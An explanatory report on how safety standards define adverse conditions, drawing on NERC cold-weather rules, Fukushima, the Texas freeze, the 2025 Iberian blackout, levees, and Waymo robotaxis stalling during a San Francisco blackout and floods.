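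Owners calculate a design temperature for each of their generating units, which NERC (2024) defines as the lowest 0.2 percentile of hourly temperatures in December, January and February since 2000. These months have about 2,160 hours, so the temperature falls below this level for a little over four hours in an average winter, or about 108 hours over 25 winters. Because cold hours cluster, a single storm lasting four and a half days could account for all 108. A power station could therefore meet the standard and still be exposed to temperatures below its design temperature throughout a disaster.

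The current version of NERC's *Extreme Cold Weather Preparedness and Operations* requires owners to recalculate the temperature at least every five years. If it falls, they have six months to update their cold-weather plans. If it rises, the plans must keep the lowest value calculated so far, so a run of mild winters doesn't weaken them.

Units that start commercial operation from October 2027 must be able to run for 12 hours at the design temperature in a wind of 20 miles per hour. Older units must be able to run at that temperature, but the standard sets no wind speed or duration for them. If an older unit cannot meet this requirement, its owner has up to two years to repair existing protection, or four to install new protection. When a unit has failed in the cold, the owner generally has to fix it before the following December, and must check similar units in its fleet.

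The exemption was the hardest part of the standard to write. The first version let owners declare that technical, commercial or operational constraints prevented them from protecting a unit. In 2023 FERC told NERC to make sure that owners could not use such declarations to opt out. The current version removes references to "reasonable cost", lists the acceptable reasons, and requires an enforcement body to check each declaration. Griffin explains in *Extreme Weather Response Risk Element* that a constraint now counts only after that body approves it. Owners must also review it every three years.

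Some of the listed reasons still depend on cost. An owner can claim an exemption if freeze protection would make it retire a unit early without an acceptable replacement, or cancel a unit under construction. FERC's *Order Approving Extreme Cold Weather Reliability Standard EOP-012-3 and Directing Data Collection* (2025) records objections from the Union of Concerned Scientists and a council of grid operators that these grounds are subjective. The criticism is fair because the owner knows far more about its power station's finances than the official who checks the claim. However, without the exemption, an owner could have to close a power station that works on all but the coldest days. FERC kept the exemption and ordered NERC to collect data on its use.

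According to owners' reports in Texas RE's *EOP-012 Update*, 99% of units can operate at their design temperature, and constraints apply to 4% of winter capacity. These early figures look good, but owners can base them on the original design or an engineering analysis without running the unit at that temperature, so the next severe storm will be a better test.

### Where each kind of rule is weak

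These rules differ in who chooses the adverse condition and in what happens when a system fails the test. Each also gives companies a different way to comply without making their systems much safer.

| Rule | Who picks the condition | Updates | After a failed test | Easiest way to game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst event plus margin (nuclear sites) | Applicant, with NRC review | New licences or NRC orders | No licence, or changes to the plant | Argue for a small margin |
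| Any single failure (nuclear safety systems) | The rule itself | Rarely needed | Redesign, repair or shutdown | Overlook shared causes |
| Factor of 1.5 (aircraft structures) | The rule lists manoeuvres and gusts | Changes to the regulation | Stronger structure | Underestimate the limit load |
| One in a billion (aircraft systems) | Manufacturer lists the failures, with FAA review | New failure data | Redesign | Rate a failure as less serious |
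| Benchmark event (TPL-008-1) | Planners in each zone | Every five years | Corrective plan or study | Choose the mildest eligible event |
| Local cold percentile (EOP-012) | A formula | Every five years | Corrective plan or exemption | Claim a constraint |

The formula in EOP-012 gives owners the least freedom to choose what weather they must prepare for, so people now argue about the exemptions instead. Aviation's one-in-a-billion target seems the strictest, but the manufacturer makes hundreds of judgements that affect whether an aircraft meets it, and few outsiders can check them. A precise number in a rule is therefore weak evidence that the rule is hard to evade.

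The consequences of failing a test matter at least as much as its severity. An aircraft that fails cannot carry passengers, and a reactor without its backup cooling has to shut down within days. No regulator can switch off a regional grid for failing a study, so TPL-008-1 has to rely on plans, deadlines and penalties. This makes it more important to choose a demanding event, since planners have several easier ways to avoid the requirements at later stages.

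### Fixed rules or a safety case

All these rules are at least partly prescriptive, because the regulator specifies a condition, a factor or a test. Under a goal-based system, the regulator sets a broad aim and the operator has to show how it will meet that aim. The operator usually does this in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For example, an operator might claim that a plant will keep its emergency power in a flood. The argument could be that one generator stands above any credible water level and has its own fuel and cables. The evidence would include surveys, flood models and test runs, and an inspector could challenge any of them.

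Britain adopted this approach for offshore oil and gas after an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Lord Cullen's inquiry recommended that every operator submit a safety case to the regulator, and regulations followed in 1992. Operators must identify hazards that could cause a major accident and reduce the risks as far as is reasonably practicable. In British law this means taking a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. The test resembles van Dantzig's weighing of costs against damage, but it deliberately favours safety.

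The best argument for safety cases is that the operator knows the system better than the regulator does. A fixed rule covers the hazards that regulators knew about when they wrote it, and a company can follow it while missing a danger specific to its own plant. A new design may not fit the rule. An operator that has to argue that its system is safe can't defend a bad design by pointing out that no rule forbids it.

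People who write a safety case usually want to reach a particular conclusion. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, which could have revealed the danger if it had been prepared carefully, but instead gave people false confidence. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the people who wrote it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work as paperwork. They had left about 40% of the hazards open.

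Prescriptive rules protect better against this kind of self-deception. An inspector can check whether a wing held 1.5 times its limit load without judging the quality of an argument. Fixed rules also treat competitors equally, and a small company can follow them without employing risk analysts. A regulator who accepts safety cases needs staff who understand the technology well enough to reject a bad one, and such people are hard to hire when the companies pay more.

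Prescriptive rules therefore suit familiar systems whose hazards engineers understand, and safety cases suit new or unusual systems. A regulator can also combine them by setting fixed minimum requirements that a safety case cannot override and requiring a safety case for everything else. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) follows a similar procedure when an aircraft has a novel feature that existing regulations did not anticipate. It writes special conditions for that design and still applies the ordinary rules to the rest of the aircraft.

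## What happens when conditions exceed the design event

A system that meets every rule can still face conditions worse than its design event. The harm then depends largely on whether the system fails gradually or all at once, and on how quickly people can restore it. A Japanese nuclear plant, the Texas grid and the grids of Spain and Portugal have faced such conditions since 2011.

### The tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi

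In the 1960s the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) designed the Fukushima Daiichi plant for a tsunami of 3.1 m, the height a tsunami from Chile had reached at a nearby port in 1960. TEPCO later raised its estimate to 5.7 m and then 6.1 m. Reactors 1 to 4 stood on ground 10 m above the sea, which seemed comfortably higher than any of these estimates.

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant off from the grid. The running reactors shut down and the emergency diesel generators started, as designed. About 50 minutes later a tsunami flooded the site to a height of about 15 m and disabled 12 of the plant's 13 emergency generators. Many stood in basements, near the switchgear that distributed their power. Two of the disabled generators, in another building, stayed dry, but the water ruined their switchgear. Flooding also knocked out the batteries for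 some of the control rooms, so operators there could not read their instruments. Three reactor cores melted, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes.

The thirteenth generator was more useful than the dozen exposed to the flood because it stood on higher ground. It also used air for cooling instead of seawater. Operators shared its power between reactors 5 and 6, whose cores survived.

In 2008 TEPCO's engineers used a government earthquake assessment to calculate a possible tsunami of 15.7 m at Fukushima Daiichi. Managers asked outside experts to study the method further and built no new defences in the meantime. The Onagawa plant, built by another company, was closer to the epicentre of the 2011 earthquake but stood almost 15 m above the sea. The tsunami there reached about 13 m, and all three reactors shut down safely.

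### Gas and electricity in the Texas freeze

Before the winter of 2020–21, the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, tested an extreme scenario with demand of about 67,000 MW and about 14,000 MW of generation out of service. Winter Storm Uri exceeded both figures in February 2021. A joint inquiry by FERC and NERC found that an average of 34,000 MW of generation was unavailable for more than two days, and that demand would have reached about 77,000 MW without power cuts.

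Across Texas and neighbouring states, freezing caused 44% of the generator failures, and fuel problems, mostly undelivered gas, caused 31%. Wells and pipelines had frozen too. Some gas companies had not registered their equipment as critical, so they lost electricity when utilities cut off customers. These power cuts reduced the supply of gas to the power stations needed to restore electricity.

Early on 15 February the grid's frequency, normally 60 Hz, stayed below 59.4 Hz for 4 minutes and 23 seconds. After nine minutes at that level, many generators would have disconnected to protect themselves, and the whole grid would probably have collapsed. Operators prevented this by ordering utilities to disconnect up to 20,000 MW of customer demand. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days. The Texas health department counted 246 deaths, mostly from hypothermia. A BuzzFeed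 News analysis of excess deaths put the toll at about 700.

### The Iberian blackout on a mild spring day

On 28 April 2025 the weather in Spain was mild and sunny, and the country was exporting about 5 GW of electricity. At 12:33 all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. Digital Substation, a trade publication, puts the lost demand at 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal. The grid operators' association ENTSO-E set up a panel of 49 experts, who described adverse conditions in the grid itself in their final report, published in March 2026.

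The central problem was high voltage. Equipment on an alternating-current grid exchanges reactive power, which flows back and forth without doing useful work. Supplying reactive power raises the voltage, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Lightly loaded lines supply it, so voltage tends to rise on sunny days, when local solar panels meet much of the demand and less power crosses the main grid.

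Power and voltage began to swing back and forth twice in the half hour before the collapse. The panel traced the first oscillation, which started at 12:03, to the power electronics that connect some generators in southern Spain. In the second, from 12:19, large parts of the European grid swung against each other. Operators reduced exports and switched lines back into service. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* explains that these steps calmed the oscillations but raised the voltage.

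The oscillations had also lowered the voltage at times, so operators had disconnected some shunt reactors, which are coils that absorb reactive power. At 12:32 only about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected, according to ENTSO-E's press briefing slides, *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026). Operators had to connect the rest by hand and ran out of time.

Most Spanish wind and solar plants made matters worse because they ran at a fixed power factor, which ties reactive power to output. At a power factor of 0.98, a plant absorbs about 20 Mvar of reactive power for every 100 MW it generates. If its output falls by 500 MW, it absorbs about 100 Mvar less, even if the voltage is already too high. Plants in most other countries with a lot of wind and solar power adjust their reactive power to hold the voltage steady.

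| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From 12:32:00 | Voltage rises, and large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect 727 MW |
| 12:33:17–18 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces disconnect 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
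| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects |

Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage at the others. The collapse took about 90 seconds from the first rise in voltage, but only 27 seconds passed between the transformer failure and complete separation from France. No control room could have diagnosed the problem and switched equipment by hand in that time.

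The voltage on the main grid was still within limits when the Granada transformer disconnected. The 400 kV side stood at 417.9 kV, according to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*, below the usual European limit of 420 kV and well below the 435 kV that Spain allowed. The Electric Power Research Institute's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) suggests that the voltage was too high on the other side of the transformer. Transformers can correct this by changing their ratio, but they typically wait 10 to 60 seconds before the first step, and the voltage in some places rose by more than 15 kV in 30 seconds.

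Spain's higher limit also left almost no room for error, because generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. Under the European scale for classifying grid incidents, Spain had no voltage violation before the total blackout. Its voltage was more than 10% above normal for 16 seconds, but a violation has to last more than 30, according to a section of the panel's report reproduced in *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026).

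### Did the blackout exceed N-1?

Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, blamed the generating companies. Its press release *The SO presents its report* (June 2025) states that events "far exceeded the N-1 safety criterion", that plants disconnected when the rules required them to stay on, and that conventional power stations absorbed too little reactive power.

The number of generators that failed is a weak defence, because N-1 is meant to stop one loss from causing others. The loss of 355 MW near Granada was small for a grid of that size. If each disconnection led to the next, as the panel believes, counting them as separate contingencies ignores how one loss caused another. The grid had passed its N-1 calculations that morning. But Red Eléctrica says its planning always assumed that generators would follow the rules, and *The Iberian Blackout* (2025), a study of the cascade, points out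 that ordinary contingency software does not check the voltage at which relays inside power plants will disconnect the plants.

The generators' account comes mainly from a review that two large power companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, commissioned from EPRI. EPRI says it assigns no blame, and it wrote the review before the panel's final report. The review found that fewer large voltage-controlling generators were scheduled that day than on any other day in 2025. One in the south-west had dropped out the night before, and Red Eléctrica had not replaced it. Operators had also made more than a hundred manual switching actions that morning.

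There had also been warnings. On 22 April the voltage in south-western Spain rose by about 20 kV in less than two minutes and exceeded 440 kV in places, and some customers or plants lost their connection. Two days later the voltage fell just as fast.

The panel's findings support parts of both accounts. Several large conventional generators delivered the required reactive power less than 75% of the time, the minimum under Spanish rules, but the rules set no penalty for this and no standard for response speed. At least ten disconnections broke the requirements. Red Eléctrica relied on manual switching and had too little fast-responding reactive capacity. An official Spanish inquiry in June 2025 had also blamed both sides, citing errors at conventional plants and "bad planning" by the operator, according to Carbon Brief's *What we do and do not know about the blackout in Spain*.

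The panel did not assign legal responsibility. The evidence that voltage control failed is strong, but the evidence about what set off each trip is much weaker. Passages quoted in WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April* (2026) show that some plant owners had no fault records and some clocks were too inaccurate to establish the exact order of events. T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* (2026) reports that the panel could not establish why most of the plants in the early trips disconnected.

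The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) judges that conditions were challenging but "should not have been unexpected or unmanageable". That seems right, given the events of the previous week. Red Eléctrica had already asked for rules requiring renewable plants to control voltage, and was waiting for the regulator to approve them.

### How optimisation can create fragility

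In 1999 the physicist Jean Carlson and the engineer John Doyle proposed "highly optimised tolerance" as a general reason why carefully designed systems sometimes fail badly. A system tuned to the disturbances its designers expect can become fragile to unexpected ones and to small flaws in the design.

Their best-known model is a forest on a square grid, in which each cell either holds a tree or is empty. Sparks land more often in some areas than in others, and each one burns every tree connected to the cell it hits. The designer wants as many trees as possible to survive on average. Empty cells can act as firebreaks but take up space, so the best layout has many where sparks are common and few where they are rare. On average, far more trees survive in this forest than in one planted at random. But a spark in an area where sparks are rare can burn a huge patch, and very large fires are much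 more common than a bell curve would suggest.

A simpler version, which Doyle and Carlson published later, shows the trade-off. Suppose area i receives a share p_i of the sparks and r_i firebreaks, and a fire there burns k/r_i trees. With R firebreaks in total, the designer wants to

minimise Σ p_i k / r_i, subject to Σ r_i = R

One more firebreak in area i reduces the average loss by about k p_i / r_i². In the best layout this reduction is the same in every area, so r_i is proportional to the square root of p_i. An area with nine times as many sparks therefore gets only three times as many firebreaks.

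In this invented example, the north gets 90% of the sparks and the south gets 10%. There are 12 firebreaks, and k is 360.

| Firebreaks | Trees lost in a northern fire | Trees lost in a southern fire | Average loss | Average loss if the shares are reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 north, 3 south | 40 | 120 | **48** | 112 |
| 6 north, 6 south | 60 | 60 | 60 | **60** |

Optimising the forest saves an average of 12 trees per fire if the designer is right about the pattern of sparks. If that pattern reverses, the optimised forest loses almost twice as many trees as the even one.

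Newman, Girvan and Farmer argued in 2002 that this fragility comes from minimising the average loss. When they made the designer averse to large losses, the forest's average yield fell slightly and the largest fires became much rarer. A minimax designer would choose the even layout in the table for the same reason. Other critics doubt the evidence for the theory. Carlson and Doyle pointed out that the sizes of real fires and blackouts roughly follow the pattern their model predicts, but so do the results of models with no designer, such as Per Bak's "self-organised criticality". The match therefore can't establish what causes the pattern.

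The theory fits part of the Iberian blackout. Engineers had designed the emergency defences for a shortage of power, which lowers the frequency, and they could not stop a rise in voltage. The theory does not fit the badly set relays, which were ordinary mistakes and not the result of optimisation.

### How levees attract what they endanger

People can also make a system more fragile by responding to its protection, for example by building behind a levee. The geographer Gilbert White described this in the 1940s, and researchers now call it the levee effect.

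Suppose a floodplain has a 5% chance of flooding each year, and a flood would do €100 million of damage. The expected loss is €5 million a year. A levee that reduces the chance to 0.5% reduces the expected loss to €0.5 million a year. If people then build on the floodplain until a flood would do €1 billion of damage, the expected loss returns to €5 million a year.

After Hurricane Betsy in 1965, Congress approved stronger defences for New Orleans and its surroundings. Raymond Burby found in 2006 that the Army Corps of Engineers had attributed 79% of the project's expected benefits to new development that the levees would make possible. Much of that development stood in low-lying areas that Hurricane Katrina flooded in 2005.

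More building behind a levee can be worthwhile. In the example above, it is worthwhile if people gain more than the extra €4.5 million a year from using the land. The incentive leads to too much building when taxpayers bear much of the loss, or when buyers don't know that the property is behind a levee. It is hard to measure how much development a levee causes, because governments tend to build levees where they already expect growth.

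### Dikes that overtop without breaching

A dike that lets some water over the top does much less damage than one that collapses. Suppose waves wash over a kilometre of dike at 30 litres per second per metre for three hours. This brings in 324,000 cubic metres of water, enough to cover a 10-square-kilometre polder about 3 cm deep. If the dike breaches instead and lets in 1,000 cubic metres per second, the water in the polder is more than a metre deep after three hours and still rising.

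Engineers can make a breach less likely by giving the landward slope a gentle gradient and covering it with good clay and dense grass, or with concrete or matting. Since 2007, Dutch researchers have tested real dikes with a machine that releases water down the slope in bursts that imitate breaking waves. Well-kept grass on clay usually survived 30 litres per second per metre of dike, far more than older design rules allowed. Weak spots such as stairs and bare patches often failed first. The federal investigation after Katrina also found that levees made of good clay often survived overtopping, while sandy ones washed away. These findings are strong evidence that well-protected slopes resist erosion, but such slopes do not protect a dike whose foundation gives way before the water reaches the top.

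### Cutting off some customers to save the rest

Grid operators can shed load, deliberately cutting off some customers so that demand does not exceed supply. If the frequency falls too fast for people to respond, relays do this automatically. In August 2019, for example, relays cut off more than a million British customers for nearly an hour after a grid failure, but the rest of the grid kept running. In Texas, operators shed load manually and kept the grid from collapsing with less than five minutes to spare.

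Texas utilities had planned to rotate the power cuts so that each neighbourhood would lose power only for a short time. But the cuts were so large that, for many utilities, the only circuits still on served hospitals and other critical users. Those utilities could not rotate the cuts, so the people who had already lost power stayed without it.

Load shedding can also be the wrong response. In Spain and Portugal it worked as designed but couldn't stop the cascade, and EPRI thinks it may have raised the voltage further, because disconnecting customers reduces the load on the lines. Load shedding can also disconnect rooftop solar. If the homes on a circuit use 20 MW and their rooftop solar produces 25 MW, the grid loses 5 MW when the circuit is cut off. The panel recommended relays that leave such circuits connected, and defence plans that respond to sudden changes in voltage as well as frequency.

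More equipment to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade on the Iberian grid. More inertia, the tendency of heavy spinning generators to resist changes in speed, would not have prevented it in the panel's simulations.

### Restarting a dead grid

Most power stations need electricity to start their pumps and fans, so a blacked-out grid needs a few that can start on their own, such as hydroelectric plants. Engineers call this a black start. Operators use each of these stations to energise a line to another station and reconnect customers in small steps, forming an electrical island. They then synchronise the islands and join them. If a neighbouring grid still has power, they can also restore supply from the border inwards.

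Spain and Portugal did both. Eight electrical islands in Spain were running by 15:30, according to Power Peak Digest, and power also came in from France and Morocco. Portugal's transmission grid was fully restored at 00:22 Spanish time, after almost 12 hours, and Spain's at about 04:00, after more than 15 hours.

The restart worked but depended heavily on outside help. Attempts to start islands failed in several regions, including Galicia and Andalusia, so operators had to power those regions from their neighbours. Solar plants that nobody could control made some islands unstable, and voice communications failed at some generators and local network companies. The panel recommended a realistic black-start test every three years and at least 24 hours of communications that don't rely on public networks.

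Texas would have had less help, because it has only small links to other grids. Most of the power stations it had contracted for a black start also suffered breakdowns or fuel problems during the storm. The cold could therefore have caused a collapse and disabled stations needed to recover from it.

### Portable pumps and generators

Portable equipment can replace systems that a disaster has destroyed, even if nobody foresaw the disaster. At Fukushima Daini, a few kilometres south of Daiichi, the same tsunami disabled most of the cooling pumps, but one power line survived. About 200 workers laid some 9 km of heavy cable by hand, mostly within a day, and connected it to the pumps. All four reactors were safely cold within four days.

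At Daiichi the improvised response came too late. Traffic and damaged roads delayed the generator trucks, and after workers had laid a cable, an explosion at reactor 1 damaged it.

In 2012 the NRC ordered American nuclear plants to keep portable pumps and generators and to protect them from the hazards that could disable the installed equipment. The industry also set up two national depots, in Memphis and Phoenix, that can deliver more within 24 hours. Most of the evidence that these measures work comes from drills, which are held with clear roads and no explosions. The core of reactor 1 at Fukushima Daiichi began to melt within a few hours of the tsunami, so a plant in the same position would have to rely on equipment already on site.

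## How AI-controlled vehicles and grid tools meet adverse conditions

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. The cars rely heavily on learned controllers, whose behaviour comes from training data rather than hand-written rules. In ordinary traffic, the cars crash less often than human drivers do. But a blackout in 2025 and several floods in 2026 left dozens of them stuck in the street, sometimes in the way of ambulances and fire engines. Grid operators use learned software mostly for forecasts and advice, so there is less evidence about how it performs in adverse conditions.

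### A good record in ordinary traffic

The best outside evidence comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas from 2021 to 2024. The cars drove about 50 million miles and had 64 crashes that a person might have reported to the police, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%).

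Companies had to report even trivial contacts, while human drivers leave many real crashes unreported. To make the comparison fair, Teoh and colleagues read the account of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it. This judgement is subjective, but they included doubtful cases in the cars' crash count. The results varied between cities. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 3% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

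Waymo had no fatal crashes in the study, but this is weak evidence that its cars have fewer fatal crashes per mile than human drivers. Human drivers were involved in about one fatal crash per 45 million miles, so cars exactly as dangerous would have had about a one in three chance of avoiding a fatal crash over 50 million miles.

The record contains even less information about bad conditions. Only two of the 64 crashes happened on wet roads, and it is impossible to calculate a rate without knowing how many miles the cars drove in the rain. The study also left out freeways, where the driverless cars did not yet operate. It counted only crashes, so its results would not reflect a car that stopped in front of an ambulance for 40 minutes.

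### The blackout of 20 December 2025

On the Saturday before Christmas, a substation fire cut off power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. The outage began at 1:09 pm and peaked two hours later at about 130,000 customers, according to Smart Cities Dive.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. If the software has low confidence in a decision to go, the car requests confirmation from a remote assistant and waits for the answer. The assistant sends advice but does not take control, and the car then normally proceeds, as Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains.

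This worked for several hours. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. At about 5 pm, however, requests for confirmation began to arrive much faster than usual, and the answers took longer. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to California's utilities regulator that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which they apparently could not proceed without outside help. This is the number of stops, not cars, although a hearing summary by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Waymo adds that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

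The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of the stops. At most 63 stops therefore ended with someone retrieving the car, which agrees with SFCTA's figure of at least 63. Some of the retrieved cars were parked out of the way of traffic.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency wrote with the city's fire, police and emergency departments, describes the effects. It identifies 42 incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Firefighters at the burning substation had to move another Waymo to make room for more crews, and a third blocked a fire crew heading to a different fire.

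During the blackout, emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times. One dispatcher spent 53 minutes on a call, mostly on hold, and the mayor eventually contacted the company himself. The hotline was meant to help when a car got stuck, but the blackout overloaded it and the remote assistants at the same time.

SFMTA admits it is hard to separate the harm done by the cars from the harm done by the outage. Its count of incidents is probably too low, because staff had more urgent work than writing reports. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved by hand, but the city documented at least four such incidents.

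### Why the requests piled up

On an ordinary evening, cars send requests for help at unrelated times, and a fairly small team can answer them. A blackout causes hundreds of cars to send requests at once. Suppose staff can clear 100 requests a minute and 150 arrive. After half an hour, 1,500 requests are waiting, and each new one waits 15 minutes. If arrivals then fall to 80 a minute, the staff need another 75 minutes to clear the backlog. Such a backlog may help explain why the city received most of its reports between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended the service.

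Service goes from good to bad abruptly. The staff can keep up with 95 requests a minute, but at 105 the queue grows by 300 an hour. Nuclear regulators look for this kind of cliff edge, which is hard to notice from a record of ordinary days.

In practice, the queue of cars waiting for staff eventually stops growing, because a waiting car makes no new requests. If each car needs an answer after every five minutes of driving, staff who answer 100 requests a minute can keep up to 500 cars moving at a time, however large the fleet is.

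| Cars in the blackout area | Moving | Waiting | Wait for each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 400 | Almost none | Almost none |
| 800 | 500 | 300 | 3 minutes |
| 1,600 | 500 | 1,100 | 11 minutes |

In this invented example, doubling the fleet from 800 to 1,600 cars only adds 800 obstacles. The real numbers are uncertain. Waymo had about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Its national fleet had more than 2,500 cars at the time of the blackout, or about 36 for each assistant. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo's representatives declined to give the ratio of remote staff to cars or say how long the stalled cars had obstructed traffic.

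Too few staff may not have been the only problem. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he explains that staff may have to free such cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately. According to *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout*, a company spokesperson also blamed poor local connectivity, but Waymo later attributed the slow answers to the number of requests in a filing. The cause matters because hiring more assistants would not help a car without a phone signal.

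Waymo has since set up alerts for sudden surges in requests for help, and it can now mark a region as in a blackout. A Waymo manager told the hearing that cars in such a region no longer need to request a human check at dark traffic lights (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). The company had introduced that check out of caution when its fleet was smaller. Giving it up is probably a good trade, since the cars handled most of the dark signals well. But fallen trees or damaged roads could still make hundreds of cars request help at once.

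A crowd caused similar trouble on 4 July 2026. CBS News' *San Francisco cracks down on where robotaxis can go during Fleet Week* reports that several robotaxis stalled in traffic lanes after a fireworks show at the Golden Gate Bridge, and that some apparently ran out of battery power. Tow trucks, stuck in the same traffic, took hours to reach them. The city announced a geofence, a boundary that robotaxis may not cross, around much of the northern waterfront for a naval festival in October.

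### Driving into water and stopping in front of it

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, reached a flooded road with a 40 mph speed limit. It slowed but drove in, and the water swept it into a creek. According to the recall documents quoted in KTRK's *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026), a car on faster roads "may slow but not stop" when it detects water that may be too deep. By this account, the software could detect the danger but responded to it wrongly.

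Ten days later, Waymo filed a recall for up to 3,791 vehicles. While its engineers worked on a permanent software fix, the company limited operations in bad weather, updated its maps and restricted access to areas where flash floods might occur.

The problem returned within weeks. On 20 May a Waymo in Atlanta drove a journalist through flooded streets several times before leaving her stranded, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026). Videos from the same storm showed another car stalled with water almost up to its headlights. Waymo paused its service in Atlanta, Nashville and four cities in Texas.

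Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes the Atlanta incident as a failure that followed a software update. That may be right, but KTRK had reported only a week earlier that Waymo was still working on its fix. The incident is therefore good evidence that the temporary limits were too weak, but poorer evidence about the permanent fix.

On 18 November, central San Francisco had 59 mm of rain, the most for that date since 1918 and nearly as much as in a typical November. Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026) reports that Waymo had monitored the storm for hours and reduced its fleet before it suspended its robotaxi service shortly after 11 am. At least five cars still got stuck in flooded streets. One passenger sat at a flooded junction for half an hour before remote staff managed to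 get the car into the right-hand lane.

Making one of these mistakes less likely makes the other more likely. The depth of water is hard to judge from its surface, so the software needs a threshold of uncertainty above which it stops the car. Suppose a fleet meets 1,000 flooded stretches of road in a storm, and 20 of them are too deep to drive through. The table compares two invented settings for the threshold.

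| Setting | Deep water: cars that stop | Deep water: cars that drive in | Shallow water: cars that stop needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 18 | 2 | 50 |
| Cautious | 20 | 0 | 300 |

The cautious setting saves two cars but creates 250 more needless obstructions. Changing the setting reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other, while better sensors or training can reduce both. TuttoTech's *Waymo sospende i robotaxi a San Francisco dopo numerosi blocchi* (2026) suggests that Waymo has chosen to make its cars stop when the situation is unclear. Five stranded cars are too few to confirm this, and they don't show that the cars did worse than human drivers, who also misjudge floodwater but can usually turn round if they stop in time.

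### Pausing the service

An automated vehicle is meant to operate only in stated conditions, called its operational design domain, which can include certain roads, speeds and kinds of weather. When conditions fall outside that domain, a taxi company can take its cars off the road, an option that isn't available for a dike in a storm.

Waymo has paused its service for bad weather several times. KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather* reports that it paused its Bay Area service on 25 December 2025 after a flash flood warning. It paused again at 4 am on 23 November 2026, five days after cars had got stuck in San Francisco and before the next storms and unusually high tides arrived. Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* quotes the company as saying that "Operating responsibly means knowing when to stay off the roads."

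Meteorologists have a simple rule for deciding when to take a precaution. If it costs C and prevents a loss of L, it is worth taking when the probability of the loss is greater than C/L. For example, suppose pausing a driverless taxi service for a day costs $1 million in lost fares and inconvenience, and a flood that stranded the fleet would cause $10 million of harm. The company should pause whenever the chance of such a flood exceeds 10%. If the forecasts that trigger a pause come true one time in four, the company is right to pause, even though three out of four pauses will look unnecessary afterwards.

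When a company pauses its service, it loses the fares, while much of the harm from a stranded car falls on other people, such as a patient waiting for an ambulance. A company that considers only its own losses will therefore pause too rarely, unless regulators or the threat of bad publicity give it more reason to pause.

Pausing robotaxi service can also make people less safe, because some passengers will travel with human drivers instead. If the crash rates that Teoh and colleagues found also held in storms, every million miles that passengers switched to human drivers would add about three crashes. Nobody knows whether they do. The harm was probably small in November, because the city had asked people to avoid unnecessary travel. It would be much larger if many people had given up their cars and needed robotaxis to escape a wildfire. Smith and a colleague have called for emergency plans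 that account for such dependence.

A pause also requires warning. Forecasters can predict a storm days ahead, but a substation fire or an earthquake comes without notice, when hundreds of cars are already on the road. During the blackout, Waymo let passengers finish their trips before it brought the cars back. Some of its facilities had also lost power. In an earthquake that blocked roads and cut off communications, the cars might have to find a safe place to stop without help.

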